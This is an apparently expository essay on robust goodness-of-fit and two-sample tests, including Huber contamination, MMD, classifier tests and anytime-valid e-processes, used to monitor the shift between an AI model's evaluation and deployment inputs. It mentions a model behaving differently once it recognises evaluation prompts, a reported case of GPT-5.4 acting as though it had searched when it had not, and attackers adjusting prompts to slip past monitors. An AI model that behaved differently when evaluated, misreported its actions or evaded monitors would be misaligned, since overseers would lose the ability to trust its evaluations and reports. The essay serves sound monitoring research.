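# Robust goodness-of-fit tests under Huber contamination as monitors of the shift between evaluation and deployment

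## The question and the concepts it needs

Before releasing an AI model, a developer evaluates it by running it on a collection of inputs and recording how often it fails, for instance by answering wrongly or by helping with a request it should refuse. After release, users send their own inputs, and someone at the company or at a regulator has to decide whether the evaluation results still apply. A statistical test of whether the inputs have changed can inform that decision. Such tests differ mainly in the kind and amount of change they treat as acceptable.

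The evaluation distribution, P, is the probability distribution of the inputs on which the developer tested the model, and the deployment distribution, Q, is that of the inputs the model receives in use. The developer has only a sample from Q, such as last week's prompts, so any conclusion about Q is subject to sampling uncertainty.

In safety work P and Q often differ by design. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in the OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, observe that developers fill their test suites with prompts chosen because they are hard, dangerous or adversarial. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two public sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from a collection of real chatbot conversations. On a word-frequency measure of similarity, benchmark prompts scored 0.18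 against one another and 0.057 against the user queries, and a neural measure gave nearly the same figures. The comparison covers only ordinary use. Real attackers' prompts may resemble the benchmarks much more closely, and Kaur knows of no large public collection that could be used to check this.

Q also changes after release. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) found that writing tasks made up 53.7% of sampled conversations in November 2023, and that use later broadened towards conversational and personal topics. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which covers India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, found that writing and technical help dominated at first, but that practical guidance and information-seeking had overtaken them by 2025. New tools, world events and the seasons also change traffic.

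How much such a difference matters depends on where the model fails. Suppose a model produces no harmful output on 520 independent prompts from P. Its harm rate under P is then below 0.57%, with 95% confidence. As Kaur points out, the same result sets no limit on the harm rate under Q without an assumption that links the two distributions. The failures could all occur on inputs that P almost never produces and Q nearly always produces.

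In practice the damage can be milder than that worst case. Williams and colleagues took old conversations, had a new model regenerate the last reply, and used the rate of misbehaviour in those replies to forecast the rate in the coming deployment. Forecasts from recent ChatGPT traffic missed the later rates by an average factor of 1.75. Forecasts from WildChat, an older public set of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were worse but still useful, missing by a factor of 2.44.

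### Hypotheses, errors and samples

A hypothesis test is a choice between two statements, the null hypothesis and the alternative hypothesis. The tester retains the null unless the data would be very improbable under it, in which case the tester rejects it and adopts the alternative. The null is called a point null if it specifies a single distribution, as in "Q equals P exactly", and a composite null if it allows a family of distributions, as in "Q lies somewhere near P".

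A test can err by rejecting a true null hypothesis or by failing to reject a false one. The probability of the first error is the false alarm rate, and testers fix a ceiling α on it in advance, usually 5%. With a composite null, the ceiling must hold for every distribution in the family, including the least favourable one. The power of a test is the probability that it rejects a false null, and it grows with the amount of data and with the distance between the true distribution and the null.

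*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, illustrates power with an imaginary school trial of a reading app. If the app raises scores by a fifth of a standard deviation, a test at the 5% level has power 0.52 with 200 pupils in each group and about 0.81 with 400. Nearly half of the trials with 200 pupils per group would therefore miss a real effect, so failing to reject the null does not show that it is true. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (Liu and Gandy, 2026) makes the same point about distributions P and Q, where failing to find a difference may only mean that the sample was too small.

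Tests also differ in what the tester knows about P. In a one-sample test, the tester has a formula for P, typically a probability density, and a sample only from Q. Some of these tests work even when the density is known only up to a constant factor, as it is in many statistical models. In a two-sample test, the tester knows P only through examples and compares them with examples from Q. An evaluation suite is normally a file of prompts with no formula for their distribution, so the two-sample setting fits it more directly. However, the file is itself a finite sample, which adds a second source of random error.

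### Looking at the data more than once

An ordinary test's false-alarm guarantee holds for a single look at a sample whose size the tester fixed beforehand. But deployment traffic arrives every day, and the operator wants to check it every day. Each look is another chance for random fluctuations to cross the threshold and trigger the alarm, so the probability of at least one false alarm rises with the number of looks, even though the probability for any single look stays at 5%.

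In the simulated school trial, where the app did nothing, a single test at the planned end gave a false positive in 5.1% of runs. Testing after every ten pupils per group, up to 100 times, and stopping at the first significant result raised that to 37.6%. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) ran a similar simulation on a stream of yes-or-no outcomes, and the error rate of a standard confidence bound exceeded its 10% limit soon after continuous monitoring began. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) notes that the probability of a false rejection tends to one as the number of tests grows without limit.

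An anytime-valid test keeps its false alarm guarantee however often the operator inspects the data and whatever rule the operator uses to stop. The usual tool is an e-process, a running score E₁, E₂, … that is never negative and whose expected value, whenever the operator stops, is at most 1 under every distribution in the null. One can picture it as the wealth of a gambler who starts with one unit and bets against the null. If the null is true, the odds are fair or worse, and the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding 20 units. The operator can therefore reject the null the first time the score reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 5%. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) states the rule in this form.

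In the school simulation, the false positive rate of three such scores was about 2%, but this low rate came with lower power. When the real effect was a fifth of a standard deviation, the scores detected it by 200 pupils per group in 17% to 21% of trials, compared with 52% for the single test planned at that size.

### The Huber ball

A composite null of the form "Q lies near P" needs a definition of "near". The one at the centre of this subject goes back to two papers by the statistician Peter Huber, from 1964 and 1965. Liu and Briol (2024), in *On the Robustness of Kernel Goodness-of-Fit Tests*, define it as the set of all distributions

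(1 − ε′)P + ε′R, with 0 ≤ ε′ ≤ ε and R any distribution whatever.

This set is the Huber ball around P. The tolerance ε is the largest fraction of contamination that the null allows, and R is the contamination. Each incoming prompt is an ordinary evaluation-type prompt with probability 1 − ε′ and comes from R otherwise. R may be a new group of users, a wave of attacks, or one prompt that a script sends repeatedly. When ε = 0, the ball contains only P and the tolerance null becomes the point null. When ε = 1, the ball contains every distribution, so no data could contradict the null.

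An evaluation's inputs might be 50% coding, 30% writing and 20% medical questions. In deployment, those shares might be 45%, 27% and 18%, with the remaining 10% of prompts on topics that were not in the evaluation.

| Topic | Evaluation (P) | 0.9 × P | 0.1 × R | Deployment (Q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 50% | 45% | 0% | 45% |
| Writing | 30% | 27% | 0% | 27% |
| Medical | 20% | 18% | 0% | 18% |
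| New topics | 0% | 0% | 10% | 10% |

Each old topic has kept nine tenths of its share, so Q is 0.9P + 0.1R, where R consists entirely of new topics. Contamination can add coding prompts to the mixture but cannot remove any, so a mixture with contamination ε′ contains at least (1 − ε′) × 50% coding. Deployment has 45%, so ε′ must be at least 0.10. The smallest contamination level for which Q lies in the ball, written ε\*, is therefore exactly 0.10. A tolerance null is true of this traffic at ε = 0.10 but false at ε = 0.05.

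The arithmetic represents each input only by its topic. It holds for full prompts only if, within each of the three topics, prompts follow the same distribution in deployment as in the evaluation. If users with coding questions have moved from Python to an obscure language, the topic shares will not show it.

A second way to measure the change is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of inputs:

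TV(P, Q) = max over sets A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

For a list of categories, total variation distance equals half the sum of the absolute differences in share, which here is half of 5 + 3 + 2 + 10 percentage points, or 0.10. The set "new topics" attains the maximum, with probability 10% under Q and zero under P. Total variation distance and ε\* agree in this example because the contamination shares no inputs with P. When the contamination and P overlap, ε\* can be larger, which affects which shifts fall inside the ball.

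### Changed inputs and changed answers

Let X be an input and Y its correct answer. Input shift, which the machine-learning literature calls covariate shift, means that the distribution of X changes while the distribution of Y given X stays the same. For example, users might ask more medical questions, but each question has the same correct answer as before. Ginsberg (2023), in *Identifying and Characterizing High Dimensional Covariate Shift with Learning Models*, treats this as a special case of distribution shift, which is any mismatch between the data used to build a model and the data it receives in use.

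The other possibility is that the right answer to a given input changes. Users may ask about an income tax threshold in the same words every week, but the old reply is wrong once a new budget changes the threshold. Podkopaev and Ramdas mention mutations that alter the symptoms of a disease, after which the same complaint may call for a different diagnosis. They doubt that real shifts often leave the answers unchanged, and they think users cannot verify the assumption that they do. A test that compares only prompts cannot detect changed answers. The topic shares could stay at 50%, 30% and 20%, with Q exactly equal to P, while the failure rate rose.

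If the answers do stay fixed, a developer can estimate the failure rate in deployment as well as raise an alarm. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) makes this assumption and reweights a model's evaluation scores to match a deployment profile. In an invented example, a model fails on 2% of coding prompts, 4% of writing prompts and 10% of medical prompts. If the evaluation is 50% coding, 30% writing and 20% medical prompts, the overall failure rate is 4.2%. If deployment swapped the coding and medical shares, the same three rates would give 6.6%. The calculation requires the evaluation to cover every kind of input that occurs in deployment. The 10% of new topics in the earlier example break this condition because they have no measured failure rate.

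The model's behaviour on a given input can also change, for example when its tools or instructions change. The largest forecasting error that Williams and colleagues report was of this kind. They forecast that in 1.7 of every 100,000 cases GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search, but the rate in production was 35.2 per 100,000. They attribute most of the error to differences between their simulated environment and the real one, and comparatively little to a change in what users asked, so a monitor of inputs would have detected little of the problem.

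### Four positions on what to test

Researchers have proposed four null hypotheses for this problem. Liu and Gandy present the first three together, and the fourth comes from Podkopaev and Ramdas.

- Testing for equality takes the point null that Q equals P and raises an alarm at any difference the data can establish, which with a large enough sample means practically any difference at all.
- Testing a tolerance takes as its null that Q lies within a stated neighbourhood of P, such as the Huber ball with ε = 0.10, and raises an alarm on evidence that Q lies outside it.
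- Demanding proof of closeness, or equivalence testing, takes as its null that Q is at least a stated distance from P, so that a rejection is the all-clear.
- Testing for harm takes as its null that the model's risk, meaning its average loss or failure rate, is no more than a stated amount higher under Q than under P.

For the traffic with 10% new topics, the equality null is false and the tolerance null at ε = 0.10 is true. An equivalence null under which Q is at a total variation distance of 0.15 or more is false, so a test with enough data should reject it and conclude that the shift is acceptably small. Whether the harm null is true depends on how often the model fails on the new topics, which the evaluation did not measure.

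## Testing whether the two distributions are identical

Most shift detectors test the point null that Q equals P. This spares the operator from deciding how large a shift is acceptable, a limit that a developer with a product to defend might set too high. The operator also does not have to specify which kinds of shift matter, so the test can catch ones that nobody anticipated. Small differences can be important, for instance if a model recognises evaluation prompts by their style and behaves differently on them.

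An equality test can also give an early warning, because the prompts are available at once, while someone has to grade the replies to measure the failure rate in deployment. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) notes that input shift is the only type of shift anyone can identify without labels (the correct answers).

The tester also doesn't have to believe that P and Q could be equal. *An introduction to how chi-square and classical exact tests often wildly misreport* (2012) concedes that models outside the physical sciences are typically inexact. But an analyst still needs to know whether a discrepancy is larger than chance would produce.

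### The permutation test based on MMD

Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, built a test on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between distributions. It starts from a kernel k, a function that scores how similar two inputs are. If x and x′ are independent draws from P, and y and y′ are independent draws from Q, then

MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y),

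where E denotes an average over the draws. If the distributions differ, inputs tend to resemble others from their own distribution more than those from the other one, and MMD² is positive.

A crude kernel assigns a similarity of 1 to a pair of prompts on the same topic and 0 to any other pair. In the earlier example of traffic with 10% new topics, the average similarity is 0.38 within P (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²), 0.3178 within Q and 0.342 between P and Q. MMD² is therefore 0.38 + 0.3178 − 0.684 = 0.0138. Practical tests usually turn each input into a list of numbers and use a Gaussian kernel, in which similarity declines smoothly with distance. MMD is then zero only if the two distributions of those lists are identical.

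An MMD estimated from samples fluctuates even when Q equals P, so the test needs a threshold. The usual way to set one is by permutation:

1. Compute MMD² between the evaluation sample and the deployment sample.
2. Pool the two samples, shuffle them, and deal them into two groups of the original sizes.
3. Compute MMD² between the shuffled groups.
4. Repeat the shuffle and the computation until there are 200 shuffled values.
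5. Reject the null if the original value is among the ten largest of all 201.

If Q equals P, the original division into two samples is no different from a random one, and its value is equally likely to have any of the 201 ranks. The false alarm rate is then at most 10/201, just under 5%, for any sample size and any kernel. This argument requires independent inputs, so it doesn't hold when a script sends a hundred near-copies of one prompt.

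The 200 recomputations make this test slow. *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2022) presents a version that avoids them and runs hundreds of times faster, but loses about a factor of √2 in power.

No such guarantee exists for power. Gretton and colleagues give a construction that defeats every two-sample test at a fixed sample size. Suppose someone draws a million prompts from a very varied P, and deployment traffic consists only of random picks from that list. Q differs greatly from P because it contains only prompts from the list. Yet about 60% of samples of 1,000 prompts from Q contain no repeats, and those samples look exactly like fresh samples from P.

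### A classifier as a test

Another test trains a classifier to tell the two samples apart. In *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) label each evaluation input 0 and each deployment input 1, shuffle them together, train the classifier on one part, and measure its accuracy on the held-out rest. If Q equals P, each held-out guess has a 50% chance of being right. With 1,000 held-out inputs, accuracy would then exceed 52.6% only about 5% of the time, so the test rejects Q = P when accuracy is above that threshold.

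Under their approximate formula for power, a test based on a classifier whose true accuracy is 52% rejects about 35% of the time with 1,000 held-out inputs and 99% of the time with 10,000. Inputs used to train the classifier can't be used to measure its accuracy. A more flexible classifier may find more differences but need more training inputs, which leaves fewer to confirm those differences.

With equal numbers of prompts from P and Q, the best possible classifier has accuracy ½ + ½ TV(P, Q), where TV is the total variation distance. In the topic example, TV is 0.10, and the best classifier labels prompts on new topics "deployment" and all others "evaluation". It is right about all the evaluation prompts and a tenth of the deployment prompts, so its accuracy is 55%.

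Lopez-Paz and Oquab tried the method on papers from a machine-learning conference, comparing subject areas such as neuroscience and deep learning. With 138 to 394 held-out papers, a small neural network detected the difference every time for all five pairs of areas. An MMD test had power between 0.88 and 1.00. However, differences between whole academic fields are large, so these results are weak evidence about power against subtle shifts.

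### How well the tests detect shifts

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared methods for detecting shift, and later work often starts from their comparison. They used two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), and altered the test sets by adding noise, rotating or moving images, removing examples of one class, or making small adversarial changes designed to fool a classifier. Each alteration affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images. They measured how often each method detected the shift at the 5% level.

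| Method | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tests on each class probability given by an image classifier | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on features from an untrained neural network | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Classifier trained to separate the samples | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The method in the top row compares the distributions of the deployed model's outputs, one class at a time, using a stricter threshold to allow for the number of comparisons. This worked better than testing the raw images, although it would miss a shift that leaves the outputs unchanged. Partial shifts were harder to detect. With 100 images, the method detected the shift in 25% of cases when only 10% of images had changed and in 64% when all of them had. With 1,000 images, it did so in 54% and 84% of cases.

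Those tests work on a fixed batch, but deployed systems receive a stream of inputs. Jang, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential Covariate Shift Detection Using Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, train the separating classifier continuously. They test the classifier on each new input before training on it, so they don't have to set data aside for testing. The detector raises an alarm when an exact confidence interval for the classifier's recent accuracy excludes 50%.

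In one experiment the stream switched from 60 breeds of dog to 60 others. The detector needed 190 images to reach an 80% detection rate, while a version that held out half of the images for testing needed 720. False alarm rates stayed below the 1% limit at every point reported. That limit applies to each check separately, so an operator who checks once a day should expect three or four false alarms a year. Jang and colleagues accept this because they want the detector to remain sensitive to shifts that begin late.

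More recent comparisons have not found a single best detector. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data and then shifted people's ages. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares one variable at a time, detected the drift on up to 90% of days. MMD with its default kernel detected almost none of it, probably because a change in one variable out of 14 barely affects the overall similarity between records. Singh also credits a correction for multiple tests with greatly reducing false alarms, but the paper's detailed results show the same counts with and without it.

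*Power Studies For Two-Sample and Goodness-of-Fit Methods For Multivariate Data* (2026) likewise found that the most powerful test depends on how the distributions differ. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) found that larger windows generally improved detection in satellite images, though the gain varied with the model and method. *What Changed?* (2026) reports that a monitor called WATCH, which updates its evidence after every input, detected abrupt changes in a synthetic stream within 34 to 51 inputs, much sooner than monitors that compare blocks of data.

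### Berkson's objection

All these methods gain power as data accumulate. The statistician Joseph Berkson described a problem with this in *Some Difficulties of Interpretation Encountered in the Application of the Chi-Square Test* (1938), and Lindsay and Liu (2009) quote his argument in *Model Assessment Tools for a Model False World*. Berkson had noticed that chi-square tests tended to reject on large data sets. He argued that the test will reject a normal curve fitted to around 200,000 real physical measurements of any kind. Testing a sample that large is "no test at all" because the result is known beforehand. Testing a small sample is no use either, since everyone agrees that a large sample is better and the tester already knows what it would show.

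Suppose medical questions make up exactly 10% of P and 10.5% of Q. The usual test statistic, z, is the difference between the observed share and 10%, divided by the standard error √(0.10 × 0.90 / n), where n is the number of deployment inputs. A two-sided test at the 5% level rejects when z is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

| Deployment inputs | Typical z | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 9% |
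| 10,000 | 1.7 | 39% |
| 100,000 | 5.3 | over 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 16.7 | practically 100% |

The shift is the same in every row. If the model fails on 10% of medical questions and 3% of everything else, the shift raises its overall failure rate from 3.70% to 3.735%. Even if the model failed on every medical question and nothing else, its failure rate would rise by only half a percentage point. A z of 17 is overwhelming evidence that the share of medical questions has changed, but it does not measure how much that change affects the failure rate.

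Real data behave in the same way. *Changing the paradigm of fixed significance levels* (2013) describes an experiment on extrasensory perception in which a supposedly gifted person tried to influence a random generator of zeros and ones. In 104,490,000 trials the share of successes was 0.5001768, and the test rejected a share of one half with a p-value of 0.0003. Lindsay and Liu found that the heights of 2,603 women passed a test of normality when recorded to a tenth of a centimetre, but failed it decisively after they rounded the heights to whole centimetres. A change in how a chat interface formats prompts could trigger a shift detector in a similar way.

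Rabanser and colleagues also found harmless shifts. Their method flagged a difference between photographs of objects taken from opposite sides, although the image classifier was just as accurate on both. It also flagged an apparently harmless shift between the original MNIST training and test sets, which researchers had assumed were split at random. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set, and comparing them directly gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰.

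The objection is weaker when the evaluation suite is small. The table assumes that the operator knows the 10% share exactly. If the operator has to estimate it from 1,000 evaluation prompts, the typical z cannot rise above about 0.5, however much traffic arrives, because the uncertainty about P remains. But the operator can instead compare deployment traffic with the topic shares in the suite itself. Those shares are known exactly, so a million deployment inputs will again expose even small departures from them.

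### Effect sizes and fixed batches

One reply to Berkson is to report the size of the difference as well as the p-value. With a million inputs, the operator could report that the share of medical questions is 10.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.44% to 10.56%. For shifts that are harder to name, the operator can report how accurately a classifier separates evaluation inputs from deployment inputs, although a weak classifier will understate the difference. Reporting the size is better than reporting only a rejection, but an automatic alarm still needs a cutoff, which sets how large a difference the operator will tolerate.

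The cutoff must also allow for sampling error, which can otherwise cause false alarms. Singh simulated monitoring with the population stability index, which banks have long used to compare histograms, and applied a customary cutoff of 0.2 regardless of batch size. With no drift, the index gave false alarms on all 30 days with batches of 50, on about 12 days with batches of 150, and on fewer than two days with batches of 200.

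The other common reply is to fix the batch size. An operator who tests 1,000 prompts a day, even if a million arrive, will rarely detect a half-point change in one topic. Lindsay and Liu similarly measure how good an approximation is by the sample size at which a test would reject it half the time. They show that this size is inversely proportional to the square of the distance that the test measures. For the blood pressures of 1,239 women, which look close to normal, it was 315 with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, 240 with a chi-square test and 220 with the Shapiro–Wilk test.

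By the same relation, a batch of n inputs sets a tolerance proportional to 1/√n. The test usually raises an alarm for shifts well above this tolerance and usually misses shifts well below it. Gretton and colleagues prove that the smallest distance detectable with MMD also shrinks as 1/√n. A hundredfold increase in batch size makes the tolerance ten times stricter. If the operator tests all of each day's traffic instead of a fixed-size batch, the tolerance is stricter on busy days than on quiet ones.

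This tolerance also depends on where the shift occurs. The next table shows how many percentage points a single topic's share must rise for a test of that share to raise an alarm about half the time.

| Topic's share under P | 1,000 inputs | 10,000 inputs | 1,000,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.1 | 0.98 | 0.098 |
| 10% | 1.9 | 0.59 | 0.059 |
| 1% | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| 0% | 0.07 | 0.007 | 0.00007 |

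In the bottom row, the tolerance instead shrinks as 1/n, because a single input on a topic that is impossible under P disproves equality. These figures don't account for how dangerous a topic is. With 1,000 inputs, a topic that starts at 10% can grow by 1.5 percentage points and usually go undetected, even if the model fails most on that topic.

Tests that look at whole inputs have the same problem, though it is harder to see. If the 10% of new prompts in the running example were spread evenly over 100 new topics instead of one, the contamination fraction and the total variation distance would still be 0.10. But MMD² with the same-topic kernel would fall from 0.0138 to 0.0039, so the test would need about three and a half times as many inputs to detect the change. At the other extreme, some tests based on the kernel Stein discrepancy, a relative of MMD for cases where P has a formula, can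 reject because of a single outlier. In the experiments of Rabanser and colleagues, the MMD test with 1,000 images detected moderate rotations and displacements 70% of the time but adversarial changes only 40%.

An operator could pick n to set the tolerance for one particular shift. But the same n would imply other tolerances for other shifts, and the operator would be discarding data that could help separate acceptable shifts from unacceptable ones. The 5% ceiling on false alarms also doesn't limit alarms over shifts that the operator considers harmless, because it applies only when Q equals P exactly. With 1,000 inputs a day, the half-point change in medical questions would trigger an alarm on about 32 days a year, compared with 18 if nothing had changed. In 1954 the statisticians Hodges and Lehmann proposed enlarging the null hypothesis to include the acceptable shifts, so that the ceiling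 would cover them too.

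## Testing whether the shift stays within a tolerance

Hodges and Lehmann's 1954 paper *Testing the Approximate Validity of Statistical Hypotheses* separates statistical significance from material significance. A difference is statistically significant if chance would rarely produce it, and materially significant if it is large enough to matter. The null hypothesis in their modified tests is that there is no material difference. For two normal populations with equal variance, for example, the null is that the means differ by no more than a stated amount.

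### A region around the hypothesised shares

The ordinary chi-square test sorts inputs into k categories and measures how far the observed counts are from those expected under P. H. T. David's encyclopedia article *Goodness of Fit* explains how Hodges and Lehmann changed it. They start from a distance between the true shares q₁, …, q_k and the hypothesised shares p₁, …, p_k. The simplest choice is

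d(q, p) = √[(q₁ − p₁)² + … + (q_k − p_k)²].

The null is that d(q, p) ≤ δ, where the tester chooses δ. The tester then computes the distance from the observed shares o to p, and from it

z = [d(o, p) − δ] / s,

where s is the estimated standard deviation of d(o, p). In large samples z is approximately normal when the true distance is exactly δ, so a test at the 5% level rejects when z exceeds 1.645. Only large values count, because a distance below δ agrees with the null.

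Medical questions make up 10% of P in the example used for Berkson's objection. Suppose the operator will accept any share between 9% and 11%. With two categories, "medical" and "other", this range corresponds to δ = 0.014. The next table gives the approximate chance of an alarm for three true shares.

| Deployment inputs | True share 10.5% | True share 11% | True share 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2% | 5% | 25% |
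| 10,000 | 0.05% | 5% | 92% |
| 100,000 | practically 0% | 5% | practically 100% |

With 100,000 inputs, the equality test almost always raised an alarm at 10.5%. The tolerance test's alarm rate at 10.5% falls towards zero as data accumulate. Its alarm rate stays at 5% on the boundary of the tolerance region and rises towards 100% outside it. With 1,000 inputs, though, the tolerance test misses a rise to 12% three times out of four, so the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the shift is small. An operator who wants positive evidence of a small shift has to test the null hypothesis that the shift exceeds the tolerance.

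Whether the null is true also depends on the distance that defines the region. Here the distance d is the square root of the MMD² with the same-topic kernel, so it too shrinks when the 10% of new prompts are spread over more topics, from 0.117 for one new topic to 0.062 for 100. With δ = 0.10, the null is therefore false for one new topic but true for 100.

Later papers use other tolerance regions. The test in *Building and using semiparametric tolerance regions for parametric multinomial models* (Liu and Lindsay, 2009) finds the distribution in the region under which the observed counts are most probable. It rejects if the counts are much less probable under that distribution than under the observed shares. *Testing Imprecise Hypotheses* (Kania, Manole and colleagues, 2025) studies how much power a test must lose as the region grows, and shows that the classical chi-square statistic is not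 the best one for this kind of null hypothesis.

### Two candidates and a clipped likelihood ratio

Huber defined the region by contamination, so the number of topics the new prompts fall into doesn't matter. The test in his 1965 paper is for choosing between two fully specified distributions, P₀ and P₁. For a monitor, P₀ could be the evaluation distribution and P₁ the distribution of traffic during a type of attack the operator has seen before.

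If one of the candidates is exactly right, the best test uses the likelihood ratio. Each input x contributes a factor p₁(x)/p₀(x), which is how many times more probable x is under P₁ than under P₀. The tester multiplies the factors and decides for P₁ if the product is large. Saha and Ramdas (2024) point out in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* that a single factor close to zero or extremely large can ruin the whole product.

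Suppose attack prompts are one in 100,000 under P₀ and 30% of traffic under P₁. The other figures in this invented example are rounded.

| Topic | P₀ | P₁ | Factor p₁/p₀ | Clipped factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 60% | 30% | 0.5 | 0.588 |
| Writing | 40% | 40% | 1 | 1 |
| Attack | 0.001% | 30% | 30,000 | 5.70 |

One attack prompt multiplies the product by 30,000, which cancels the evidence from about 15 coding prompts. Suppose 95% of the traffic comes from P₀ and the other 5% from a script that keeps sending the same attack prompt. A typical batch of 100 then has 57 coding prompts, 38 writing prompts and 5 attack prompts. The product is 0.5⁵⁷ × 30,000⁵, or about 170,000, which is overwhelming evidence for P₁, even though most of the traffic comes from P₀ and the share of attack prompts is far below the 30% expected under P₁. If attack prompts had been impossible under P₀, the first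 one would have made the product infinite.

Huber's remedy is to surround each candidate with a contamination ball and to limit every factor to a range from c′ to c″:

clipped factor = max{c′, min{c″, p₁(x)/p₀(x)}}.

The two limits depend on ε and on the candidates. Here, for ε = 0.05, they are 0.588 and 5.70. With these limits, an attack prompt cancels only about three coding prompts, and the product for the same 100 prompts is less than one billionth, which correctly favours P₀. The test can still recognise an attack, because the product of the clipped factors exceeds a million billion for a typical batch of 100 prompts from P₁, 30 of them attack prompts.

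### The least favourable pair

The limits c′ and c″ come from asking which distribution in each ball is hardest to tell from the other ball. Contamination of P₀ looks most like P₁ if it consists entirely of attack prompts, since they have the largest factor. Contamination of P₁ looks most like P₀ if it consists entirely of coding prompts. Adding 5% of each gives these two distributions:

| Topic | Hardest case near P₀ | Hardest case near P₁ | Ratio |
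|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 57.0% | 33.5% | 0.588 |
| Writing | 38.0% | 38.0% | 1 |
| Attack | 5.0% | 28.5% | 5.70 |

The ratios in the last column equal the clipped factors, so Huber's clipped test is the ordinary likelihood ratio test between these two distributions, which statisticians call the least favourable pair.

If a test keeps its error rates within given limits for this pair, it does so for every distribution in both balls. Any other distribution in the ball around P₀ produces the factor 5.70 at most as often as the hardest case does, and the factor 0.588 at least as often. The product is then no more likely to cross a given threshold, so the false alarm rate is highest in the hardest case. The same argument with the directions reversed shows that the rate of missed attacks is highest for the pair's other member. *Old Bands, New Tracks* (2015) describes the pair both as the distributions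 that maximise the error probabilities and as the two that are as similar as possible.

In general, contamination goes where the ratio p₁/p₀ is most extreme, and with more categories it may spread over several. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) notes that a least favourable pair also exists if total variation balls replace Huber balls, and that the resulting test again clips the ratio. Some other kinds of neighbourhood have no such pair.

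The method has three requirements, some harder to meet in monitoring than others. First, the balls must not overlap, because a distribution in both would satisfy both hypotheses. Saha and Ramdas therefore assume that ε is less than half the total variation distance between the candidates, or less than 0.15 in this example.

Second, the tester has to supply ε. *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* (2015) argues that nobody can estimate the contamination fraction when the contamination is unspecified, and concludes that Huber's test is not applicable. This is a serious problem for a scientist who wants to allow for an unknown number of bad measurements, but less serious for a monitor, whose operator chooses ε according to how much change is acceptable.

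The third requirement is exact knowledge of P₀ and P₁, which is hard for a language model's operator to meet. *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Wasserstein Uncertainty Sets* (2021) considers what happens if the tester has only a sample from each candidate and treats the samples as the distributions. The likelihood ratio is then infinite for any input that appears only in the second sample and zero for any that appears only in the first, and Huber's formulas give no meaningful test. Two files of prompts rarely share an exact wording, so almost every prompt would have a ratio of zero or infinity. The operator would first have to sort prompts into categories or model their distribution in some other way.

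### An anytime-valid version

Huber's test was already sequential. The tester updates the product after each input, rejects the null once the product reaches an upper threshold b, and accepts the null once it falls to a lower threshold a. But Huber gave no method for choosing thresholds that give a particular false alarm rate. Saha and Ramdas provide one by building an e-process, whose expected value under the null is at most 1.

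The example shows why clipped factors can serve for this. In the hardest case near P₀, the average factor is

0.57 × 0.588 + 0.38 × 1 + 0.05 × 5.70 = 1.

The factor averages 0.75 under P₀ without contamination and at most 1 under every other distribution in the ball, so the product of the factors is an e-process for the whole ball. At a 5% false alarm rate, the operator raises the alarm when the product reaches 20. If the traffic switches to P₁ just as monitoring begins, the alarm comes after roughly ten prompts. The unclipped product would normally cross the threshold at the first attack prompt, but it would do the same for a stray attack prompt in ordinary traffic.

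Their false alarm guarantee also covers contamination that depends on the past. The distribution of each new input, given the past, may change from one input to the next, provided it stays within total variation distance ε of a distribution in the original null. This is useful against attackers, who see which prompts get through and adjust the next ones.

Saha and Ramdas then replace each single candidate with a family of candidates, so the operator doesn't need to know exactly what an attack will look like. They measure performance by the growth rate, which is the average increase in the logarithm of the score per input when the alternative is true. As the tolerance ε shrinks to zero, this rate approaches the best that any test without protection against contamination could achieve, so when ε is small, the protection lowers the growth rate only slightly.

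### Shifts in any direction

A two-ball test is designed to detect only the alternative that the operator has specified. Suppose the traffic in the example changes to 10% coding and 90% writing, with almost no attack prompts. Coding has lost five sixths of its share, so the smallest contamination level ε\* is 0.83, far above the tolerance of 0.05. Each writing prompt multiplies the score by 1 and each coding prompt multiplies it by 0.588, so the score drifts towards zero and the test will almost certainly never raise an alarm. This is how Huber designed the test to behave, since the traffic is no more like P₁ than P₀ is. But a deployment monitor has to detect shifts that nobody predicted, so its alternative must be everything outside the tolerance.

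No least favourable pair is available for this wider problem. An alternative that includes everything outside the ball also includes distributions just beyond its edge, and a test designed for the hardest of those would have essentially no power. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs*, solve the problem for inputs that fall into a finite number d of categories. Their null is that Q lies within total variation distance ε of P. The test learns the alternative from the traffic as it goes:

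1. Estimate the deployment shares from the inputs so far, adding one imaginary input to each category so that no estimate is zero.
2. If the estimate lies inside the ball, set every factor for the next input to 1.
3. Otherwise, divide each estimated share by the share under P, and clip the ratios between two limits computed from ε and the estimate.
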